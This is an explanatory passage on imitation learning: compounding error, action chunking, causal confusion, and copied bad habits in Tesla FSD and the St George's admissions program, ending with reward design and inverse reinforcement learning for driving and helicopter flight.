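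DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, and the expert's answers can mislead the learner. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) discusses experts that have information the learner lacks, such as a program that can read the exact state of a simulator. Such an expert never demonstrates actions taken to gather information. If it already has the position of every pedestrian, it has no reason to edge forward to see round a parked lorry, but a car that relies on a camera does.

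### When copying alone is enough

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid errors that grow with the square of the horizon, even when it learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't ask the expert more questions.

The argument is simplest when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose training can choose from a million policies, one of which behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and it picks one that matches 1,000 recorded runs from beginning to end. A policy that departs from the demonstrator in at least 2% of runs has a chance of at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, of matching all 1,000. Even with a million candidates, it is very unlikely that any policy this bad would match every run. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 2% of runs, and each of those runs can have at most T spoiled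 steps. The average number of spoiled steps per run is then at most 0.02 × T, which is 2 for runs of 100 steps and 20 for runs of 1,000.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't happen together. It took the 2% as the error rate per step, then assumed that each error spoiled a different run. But if only 2% of runs contain an error, at most 2% can be spoiled. When a failed run counts the same however long it is, as when all that matters is reaching the destination, the limit doesn't grow with the horizon.

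If the policies give probabilities instead of fixed actions, the logarithmic loss used for the email filter serves the same purpose. The loss for a run is the sum of the losses for its decisions, so it measures how probable the policy makes the whole run.

These results require that one candidate policy match the demonstrator exactly and that a single policy handle every step. If training fits a separate policy for each step, the error again grows with the square of the number of steps. This can also happen when the demonstrator acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Under the same broad assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that asking an expert during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on plain cloning in general.

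In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, which fits the theory. But the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a network can presumably copy more closely than it can copy a person. The researchers accept that the instability others have reported probably does arise in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

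### Steering is a matter of degree

A steering angle can take any value, so a learned policy will nearly always be slightly off. The argument from exact matches, which are possible with words or button presses, therefore no longer applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is far worse than growing with the square of its length.

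Suppose a van tends to straighten itself, so that each step removes a tenth of any drift. If the policy adds a new error of one millimetre at every step, the total drift never exceeds ten millimetres. But suppose the policy reacts to drift in slightly the wrong way, so that each step makes the drift a tenth larger. A drift of one millimetre then grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

The theorem covers vehicles and machines that straighten themselves and an expert whose actions are smooth and predictable. The proof sets up two possible machines, each with its own expert. The reactions that steady one machine make the other unstable, and the recordings don't show which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't match the recorded actions. Any smooth policy that does match them will make one of the two machines unstable. This holds for every way of learning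 from the recordings alone, including methods that first infer a reward.

In a simulation of one such machine, applying no control led to larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and this approach ended up doing better than every learned policy.

The theorem proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show that ordinary driving is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, which Pomerleau achieved with his shifted pictures. They found that more complicated policies can help too, such as diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action. If the machine is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a hand, no method that uses only recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth in errors.

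### Acting in chunks

Most robot policies now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one camera image and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy processes another image. This is surprising, because using new images less often should make a robot clumsier. Some robots act for as long as a second without new information, and a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 13 metres in that time.

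In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit in terms of stability. If the van in the example reacts wrongly at every step, its drift more than doubles in eight steps (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). If it reacts wrongly once and then follows a fixed plan for seven steps, its drift falls to about half (1.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.53), because the van tends to straighten by itself. They proved that long enough fixed plans, or chunks, prevent errors from growing exponentially when the machine is stable by itself.

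For machines that aren't, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. This serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted pictures but needs no geometry. It also doesn't require an expert to answer questions after every round of training, yet on a simulated running robot it did about as well as more elaborate methods that do.

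Two studies from August 2026 dispute how much of chunking's success comes from this. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at a time from an image taken several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policy did as well as chunking or better. A person's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, probably because people take time to react. The delayed policy captured this delay without committing to a sequence of actions.

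Lazzati and colleagues found that delay didn't account for the whole benefit of chunking in every task, and they proposed a further cause, implicit ensembling. A network that predicts 20 actions from one image learns how the image relates to the current action, to the action one step later, and so on, so it contains something like 20 slightly different policies. A mixture of policies is usually more robust than one alone. When they ran a chunking network one action at a time with a randomly chosen delay, it matched ordinary chunking in all their simulated and real settings.

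Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasize memory most. People use what happened a few seconds ago to decide what to do, whereas most robot policies receive only the last one or two images. If a person pauses before inserting a part, a single image of the motionless hand doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, so a policy that decides afresh at every step may stay paused. A chunk, which is a sequence of actions carried out without checking new images, gets the robot through the pause.

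Zeng and colleagues used automated demonstrators to test when it helps a robot to carry out a chunk of several actions before looking again. Robots generally did best looking after every action if the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current scene, but longer chunks helped if the demonstrator relied on memory. Once the robot's policy was given a long enough history of images, chunks lost this advantage and the policies that looked most often did best.

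Zhang and colleagues had found that chunks still helped on one difficult task when the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest this was because the training set was small, which would make compounding error worse, or because keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that failed about 30% of the time had distorted the data. In their own experiments, Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 demonstrations per task, and compounding error mattered there, but usually much less than memory. The two positions are close, since the stability proof shows what chunking can prevent and the experiments measure how much of that danger remains when data is plentiful.

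### Learning to brake because the car is braking

A longer memory has its own risk, which is one reason most policies have so little. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. Both learn from pictures taken inside the car, but only one policy's pictures show the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both policies reach a low training loss, but on the road only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

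To see why this rule scores so well, suppose a recording has 1,000 pictures and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 pictures each. The light shows what the driver was doing one picture earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only for the first picture of each braking episode and the first picture after it, so it makes 20 mistakes and is right 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

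Testing on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, since the light is just as good a clue there. Once the policy controls the car, the light shows the policy's own last action instead of the driver's, so it is no longer useful. The policy itself causes this distribution shift. Someone who only checked the policy's predictions against recordings might well conclude that it braked for pedestrians.

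De Haan and colleagues deliberately caused this failure in several simple control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the demonstrator's moves better but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without a record of the car's recent path.

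| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information had the lower error on recordings, but it had almost twice as many collisions.

Pomerleau had met a simple version of this problem in the 1980s. ALVINN had an extra output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was the answer for the previous picture. The answer hardly ever changed from one picture to the next, so the network could have copied the input. Early in training, Pomerleau therefore set that input to random values, which forced the network to work out the answer from the picture.

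de Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They trained one network with many different combinations of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for each combination. To find the right combination, they either asked an expert about situations where these policies disagreed, or let the policies act and compared their rewards. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. However, the inputs have to be separated into meaningful parts first, and a camera image doesn't come with the brake light as a separate item.

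*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common misleading clue, the learner's own previous action. Knowing which clue to suppress makes the problem easier, and the method works entirely from recordings. The name "copycat problem" has stuck, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Some have attributed these failures to distribution shift and denied that causal confusion is involved.

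Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures a standing hazard of imitation learning, because each remedy has worked for one case and none has been shown to transfer to another. They studied a small module that learns to correct a large robot model from an operator's interventions. If the large model moves the arm five millimetres and the operator would have moved it three, the module should learn a correction of minus two millimetres. They proved that if the module receives the large model's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The module can cancel the five-millimetre movement and supply the three-millimetre one itself, so it gains nothing from the large model's skill. They therefore withheld that input. In a test of plugging a connector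 into a socket, the success rate rose from 10% to 53.3% after two hours of human data.

Driving researchers still design their training around the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an openly published driving policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Most of those hours are uneventful, so a policy can predict a car's future speed quite well by assuming the speed won't change. Such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Points that mark the intended route cause a similar problem, because the policy may steer towards a point even when it lies off the road.

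KE:SAI deals with both problems by initially withholding the inputs that the network could rely on too heavily. In the first stage, the network learns only to interpret camera images. In the second, it also receives the car's speed and learns to plan a path. In the third, it receives up to three route points, but training removes each one with a probability of 91%, so about three-quarters of the examples (0.91³) contain none. Adding the route points late worked better than providing them from the start with the same amount of computation.

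The recipe also addresses a fault that Pomerleau noticed in 1988. When ALVINN came to a fork, it often gave high values to two very different directions, and the steering swung between them. A modern network that predicts a single path can make a worse error by averaging the paths it learned from. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, the average path runs between the two roads. KE:SAI therefore used a diffusion model, which can learn both paths and output one of them.

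### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

All these methods produce a policy that always chooses an action, even when its examples don't show what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes policies that can also stop. It gives the example of a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then drives into a blizzard. An ordinary cloned policy might attempt a normal turn and crash, whereas the proposed policy should pull over.

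The method requires two kinds of recording. Recordings from familiar conditions include both the situations and the expert's actions, while those from new conditions include only the situations. For example, a dashcam video of an experienced driver in snow shows the road but not how far the driver turned the wheel.

A program first finds all the policies that match the expert's recorded actions. These agree on dry roads but may differ in snow. The program picks one to drive and uses the snow recordings to choose a small group of others as validators. The car stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. If all the matching policies were validators, at least one of the millions would nearly always disagree, and the car would hardly move. Goel and colleagues proved that a small group is enough, and that its size doesn't depend on the length of the journey. Cohen, Hutter and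 Nanda describe an imitator that uses disagreement in a similar way, but asks its demonstrator for help instead of stopping.

The guarantee limits both how often the car stops in familiar conditions and how much worse than the expert it does in new conditions before it stops. With a million candidate policies, the theorem needs about two million recorded runs of each kind to guarantee with 95% confidence that both are below 10%. Halving the limit takes four times as many recordings, whereas halving Foster and colleagues' limit for unchanged conditions takes only twice as many. These figures are for policies without randomness, and random ones need more data.

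The theory also leaves out any harm that occurs after the car stops, so stopping in the fast lane of a motorway scores the same as pulling over. Someone has to separately design a safe way to stop. The guarantee is again relative to the expert, so a car that rolled through stop signs exactly as the drivers it learned from did would fully meet it.

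## When the examples record bad habits: stop signs and medical-school admissions

Compounding error makes a car drive worse than the people it learned from. Even a car that avoids this error completely will share those people's bad habits. Many drivers, for instance, slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping.

### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, streamed a test drive of version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". A network trained on video from Tesla owners' cars had replaced the code, and the new version had no lines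 of code for slowing down at speed bumps or halting at stop signs.

At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign and rolled over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said data Tesla had analysed showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the car to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

Ordinary behaviour cloning would not have produced that result. Suppose recordings contain 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, and the drivers stop completely in five of them. The training loss is lowest, at about 0.03 per approach, when the policy gives a full stop a probability of 0.005. A policy that stops with probability 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.6, because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to what happened in the other 995 approaches. Training would therefore turn a policy that almost always stops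 into one that usually rolls through, and a million more recordings of the same drivers would only make it match their behaviour more closely.

Tesla's 0.5% depends on how still a car has to be to count as stopped, and a looser definition might give a higher figure. But even if 20% of drivers stopped fully at stop signs, a car that always took the most probable action would never do so.

Hand-written rules can also produce rolling stops. Tesla's engineers had earlier written a feature that let cars pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In early 2022, after talks with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars to disable the feature with a software update. Version 12 had learned the behaviour from examples, so there was no separate feature to disable, and Tesla had to change what the network learned.

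### Speeding in Brussels

In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD for three days over about 400 km. In *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (Johanna.be, 2026), published that September, the group reports that the car broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region. In those stretches the car averaged 44 km/h. According to the World Health Organization, a collision at that speed is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 30 km/h. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, the car went too fast in 42% of cases.

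Belgium also has cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists, but the car repeatedly tried to. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the supervising driver had to abort the overtaking several times, and that the car's screen didn't show the correct speed limit in any of the six cycle streets tested. Despite that article's title, Johanna.be found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

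The test can't establish that the car had learned to speed from human drivers, because it may have been using the wrong limit. Its screen showed the wrong figure in 90% of the 30 km/h zones, and in many cases the system had recognised the 30 sign correctly and then displayed 50. If the software that controlled the speed used the same figure, a car doing 44 km/h was driving 6 km/h below the limit it had registered. The Brussels region made 30 km/h its default in 2021, while 50 km/h remains the usual limit in most other Belgian towns, so a system that fell back on the national default would make this kind of mistake. A University of Queensland account (2026) of 100 days with FSD on Australian roads also describes trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

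FSD's Speed Offset setting could also have caused some of the speeding. It lets the car exceed the posted limit by an amount the driver chooses (GoAuto, 2026). The European version has this setting in place of American driving styles such as "Sloth" and "Mad Max", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. If the car had the correct limit of 30 km/h, it would have needed an offset of 14 km/h, almost half the limit, to reach 44 km/h. Johanna.be's summary of its results doesn't include the offset the testers used.

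The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety campaign group, argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that regulators should reject the speed offset setting. Its objection would apply even if the network had never copied a speeding driver, because people built the offset into the car.

Copied habits remain a plausible cause. A Tesla study released in September 2026 found that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic, as Reuters noted in *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). A network trained on human driving could well behave like this. But ETSC also wants regulators to reject a second function, Contextual Max Speed, so the car's choice of speed doesn't come only from copied driving. Copied speeding also wouldn't explain the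 wrong number on the screen.

The overtaking on cycle streets may have a different cause. Passing a slow cyclist is normal and legal on most roads. If Tesla's recordings contain few cycle streets, the car may have been copying good driving from other roads in a place where the rules are different. That would be distribution shift, and examples from careful Belgian drivers could help correct it.

Testers could separate some of these causes by repeating the drive on the same streets with the offset at zero and comparing stretches where the screen showed 30 with those where it showed 50. If the car kept to 30 whenever it displayed 30, the main fault would be in how it keeps track of limits. If it still drove at 44 there, copied driving or the Contextual Max Speed function would be the more likely cause.

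### The European approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. RDW's own tests included more than 1,000 runs, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The approval covered only the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it. In June, Belgium became the fifth member state to allow the system, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026). Belgium had first required a 5,000 km test, which EVwire says was designed to cover situations specific to Belgian roads, including bicycle streets.

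RDW said it would consider the findings of Johanna.be's report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts as it takes in new information, and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible". New information could help if the car is misreading speed limits. But if the car has copied speeding drivers, more recordings of the same traffic would reinforce the habit.

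The ministry also pointed to Tesla's data as evidence that the system could prevent accidents. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard compares collision rates by type of road, but the company acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for congestion, weather or time of day. Drivers may switch FSD on mainly when driving is easy.

EU countries may vote on bloc-wide approval of the system on 15 December 2026. Approval needs 15 of the 27 states, together representing 65% of the EU's population. Italy's support in November brought the number of states in favour to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). On 4 December France's transport minister, who had refused the system in July, announced that France would vote for it (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before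 the system, newly named Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, can get EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

### Choosing medical students

The law sets a standard for stop signs that doesn't depend on what drivers do. A bad habit is much harder to notice when people use examples because nobody has written down a standard.

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected about three-quarters of them on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, an admissions assessor there, wrote a computer program to do this first round of selection. He studied how his colleagues made their choices and adjusted the program until its results matched theirs. By 1979 the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson described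 the outcome in a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A blot on the profession*.

The program turned the information on each form, such as exam results, into a score that decided who got an interview. The form didn't ask about race, so the program classed applicants as Caucasian or non-Caucasian by their surname and place of birth. A non-European name could worsen the score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average.

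In 1986, two of the school's lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex in admissions. This discrimination may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview. The Commission also concluded that the program had reproduced the bias already present in the panel's choices rather than introducing a new one. St George's later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

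The school could not have learned any of this from the program's high agreement with the panel. Suppose the panel unfairly turned away 60 people a year and interviewed 60 others in their place. A fair program that otherwise made the same choices as the panel would disagree with it about those 120 people. Its agreement over 2,500 applications would be 95.2%, close to that of Franglen's biased program. Adjusting the fair program to agree with the panel more often would reintroduce the discrimination.

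Franglen did by hand what a training program now does automatically, and this made the bias easier to find. Investigators could look up how many points an applicant lost for a name. A neural network trained on the same decisions would spread the effect over thousands of parameters, so investigators would have to test for it by changing the name on a form and checking whether the score changed. Deleting surnames from the data wouldn't be enough to remove the bias, because a network could get much of the same information from an applicant's birthplace or school.

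### Selecting better examples

The most direct remedy is to train only on examples from people who do the task well. During the 2023 test drive, Musk said that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla employed people to grade video clips and told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

Keeping only the good examples takes a lot of data when good behaviour is rare. If only one driver in 200 stops fully, collecting 10,000 full stops means recording two million approaches to stop signs. Tesla can record that many because it has millions of cars on the road. A medical school with 2,500 applicants a year would have too few records left if it threw most of them away.

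Developers could instead keep every recording and count the good ones more heavily. In the example with 1,000 approaches, each of the five full stops would have to count about 19,700 times for the policy to learn to stop with probability 0.99. One clip mislabelled as a full stop would then have as much influence as 19,700 ordinary clips.

The selected examples may also be unusual in other ways. Perhaps most drivers who stop completely do so because another car is crossing. A network trained on those clips might learn to stop for crossing cars and ignore the sign, much as de Haan and colleagues' car learned to brake when its brake light was on. Tesla would also need examples of full stops at empty junctions, which are presumably the rarest.

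Selecting good examples is even harder in admissions, because you can rarely tell from a single rejection whether it was unfair. The discrimination at St George's was visible only across many decisions. To get fair examples, the school would have had to remove names and birthplaces from old applications and ask people to mark them again. Those people might have had other prejudices that nobody had thought to check for.

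### Adding rules

Developers can also let the network learn from people and then check what it proposes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does this with a separate system on board the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break them. The checker is partly learned rather than entirely hand-written, but the limits it enforces don't depend on what most drivers do.

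A check of this kind could stop a car from rolling through a stop sign. It would have helped less in Brussels if the car had the wrong speed limit, because driving at 44 km/h passes a check against a limit of 50. Somebody also has to supply the rules for every place the car drives, including Belgian cycle streets, and keep them up to date. Waymo relies on detailed, continuously updated maps as well as cameras, lasers and radar. This gives its cars more than one source for facts such as speed limits, but it is expensive.

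Rules are also limited by how well people can state them. It is easy to write a rule for stopping completely at a stop sign, but hard to write one for choosing the applicants who will make the best doctors, which is why St George's relied on a panel. The school could have banned any use of names, but that rule wouldn't have identified a good applicant.

### Training beyond human driving

A car can avoid copying human habits if it learns by trial and error in a simulator. *DriveZero*, published in September 2026 by a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving system trained without human trajectories. The team first trained a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. Recordings of real traffic supplied the starting scenes and the places the car should reach, but the teacher earned no reward for driving like the person in the recording. Training ran almost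 200,000 simulated scenes at once on 96 graphics processors and took about 21 hours.

The team had to write a reward function instead. At each step, the teacher receives

reward = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆ / 110)

The term h is a penalty, such as −1 for a collision, and d is 1 if the run has just ended in a serious failure and 0 otherwise. The bonus g is 0.5 the first time the car comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six q values are scores from 0 to 1 for crossing lanes, keeping to the centre line, avoiding the kerb, comfort, time to collision, and speeding. A run lasts 22 seconds and has 110 steps, so a perfect run earns 1 for quality and 0.5 for arriving. Because the six scores are multiplied, a car that scores 0.5 for speeding at every step loses half of the quality reward even if its other scores are perfect.

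None of the terms covers traffic lights. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything can still earn the full 1.5, while one that waits may lose the 0.5 if the run ends before it arrives. The team measured violations separately, and the omission seems to have done little harm. On a difficult two-stage test, the teacher scored 99.6 and 98.1 out of 100 for obeying traffic lights, about the same as systems that learned from people. Crossing traffic probably makes running a red light risky enough to discourage it, and the goals came from the journeys of drivers who mostly obeyed the lights. Neither would necessarily prevent a car from running a red light on an empty road at night.

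The finished system, which has only cameras, then learned to imitate the teacher. On a standard test it scored 95.3, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings.

| Part of the score | Human drivers | DriveZero, with extra simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 100 | 99.4 |
| Keeping clear of imminent collisions | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
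| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The human drivers did better on all three safety measures, but DriveZero scored higher overall because it made more progress. In the Xiaomi team's illustrated examples, the human driver hesitated or stayed still although the road was clear, so some of that extra progress is a real improvement. Whether it is worth the lower safety scores depends on the weights somebody chose for each measure. DriveZero also proposes 64 paths and takes the one it predicts will do best on this same score, which the human drivers were not trying to maximise. Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET scores in much the same way.

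Human driving was still a good source of examples. In a smaller version of the experiment, a system trained on human trajectories scored 93.9, and one trained on the teacher's scored 93.6. Training on the teacher's examples gave a higher score, 94.4, only after the team also had the teacher drive to different destinations from the same starting scene. Recordings of human driving can't supply those extra examples, because the driver took only one route from each scene.

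Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. To find bad driving, the company built a separate AI system called the Critic, which examines simulated and real journeys for problems ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Waymo kept it separate because the driving software might otherwise be "grading its own homework". The Critic can catch habits that the driving software has learned, but Waymo's engineers still had to decide which kinds of driving it should flag.

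## Helicopter flight: inferring the pilot's goal from demonstrations

A car that copies people's driving also copies their rolling stops. It could avoid this by learning what drivers are trying to do and doing it better than they do. In the 2000s, researchers at Stanford University took this approach with model helicopters, which flew stunts more accurately than the pilot who had demonstrated them.

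### Several imperfect flights, one intended path

The radio-controlled helicopters were about 1.4 metres long and weighed about 5 kg. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes an early stage of the project, when a pilot's flights helped the team find a model of the helicopter's physics and a reward function. The team still wrote the helicopter's intended path by hand. This worked fairly well for flips and rolls but failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. Nobody managed to write down a tic-toc path that the helicopter could fly, because angle, thrust and movement affect one another in such complicated ways.

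The team's pilot, identified as Garett Oku in Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, could fly these stunts, but never perfectly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore recorded about ten flights of each manoeuvre and kept the best five or so. They treated each flight as an imperfect copy of a single path the pilot had in mind. If the mistakes differ from flight to flight, what the flights have in common should be close to what he intended.

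Simply averaging the flights doesn't work, because the pilot goes through the manoeuvre at a slightly different speed each time. If one flight has reached the top of a loop while another is still at the bottom, their average position is the middle of the loop, where the pilot never meant to be. The average path may also be one that no helicopter can fly. The team's program instead alternated between two steps:

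1. Given a guess at the intended path, match each moment of each flight to a moment on that path, allowing the flight to run ahead or fall behind.
2. Given those matches, find the path that best fits all the flights and also obeys the helicopter's physics.

The program lined up the flights using a version of expectation-maximisation, the procedure that IBM's translation group used to infer which words corresponded. During some stunts, the team's general model could misjudge the helicopter's vertical acceleration by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity. Lining up the flights also let the program find where in the manoeuvre these errors occurred and correct for them.

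The team also built in its own knowledge that a helicopter should stay in one place during a flip and that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. It did not specify that loops should be round, but the loops in the inferred path were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's.

Finally, the team chose a reward function that penalised the helicopter for straying from the inferred path. Twenty times a second, a controller worked out the best commands for the next two seconds. On its first attempt at a complete airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres from the intended position, and data from that flight helped reduce the error to 1.75 metres. The learned tic-toc worked on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. His opinion matters because the team measured accuracy against a path that a program had inferred, and only he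 could confirm that he had meant to fly it.

The helicopter also kept its position about twice as well during rolls as it had with the handwritten path. Some of that improvement came from the better physics model, which the team introduced along with the learned path.

A path is also easier to edit than a policy that links instrument readings to stick movements. To land with the engine off, the team stretched the pilot's best demonstration of the final slowdown so the helicopter ended with no forward speed. All 25 test landings were gentle. For "chaos", a stunt in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning, the pilot demonstrated only the flips. The team changed the controller to ignore which way the nose pointed, then added a spin of 320 degrees per second.

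### Inferring a reward

A recorded path can serve as the goal for a helicopter in an empty sky, but not for a car on a motorway, because the traffic is different every time. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted to learn what trade-offs a driver makes, such as speed against a safe distance. Both could drive, but neither believed they could write down a reward function for driving well.

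Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable facts about a situation, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_k × feature k

The program has the list of features but not their weights. The average reward over a whole run is the same weighted sum of the average feature counts, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's average counts earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

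The guarantee also covers an approximate match. Let d₁ to d_k be the differences between the learner's average counts and the demonstrator's, none of them larger than ε. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, a slightly simplified version of Abbeel and Ng's proof takes two lines:

|difference in reward| = |w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_kd_k|

≤ |w₁|ε + |w₂|ε + … + |w_k|ε ≤ ε

Their method finds a matching policy in four steps:

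1. Start with any policy and calculate its average feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a margin larger than ε.

Picking one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run then gives a mixture that closely matches the demonstrator. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the "reward" in step 2 is a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the imitations so far, and the next policy is trained to be classified as the demonstrator.

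Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simple motorway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The driver's first priority was to avoid collisions in the "nice" style and to hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" style. The figures below are roughly shares of driving time.

| Style | Driver | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
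| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 |
| Nice | Learned policy | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Nasty | Learned policy | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 |

The method reproduced dangerous driving as readily as safe driving, and it doesn't guarantee that the reward weights are right. In another driving style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned policy did the same, but its weights gave a small positive reward for collisions, as if the driver had slightly preferred them.

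The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the list leaves out cyclists, a policy can match every average and still drive much closer to cyclists than the demonstrator did. The method also runs reinforcement learning in every round, so it needs a simulator or some other way to practise.

However, the method can work with far fewer demonstrations than its theoretical guarantee requires. In a test on a large grid with 64 features, a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. For that grid, Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires about 400,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner falls short of the expert by no more than 5% of the highest possible reward.

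### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Matching the demonstrator is enough if the learner stays in the same environment and only has to do as well as the demonstrator. The learner needs the right reward to do better or to cope with a new environment, but demonstrations usually fit more than one reward.

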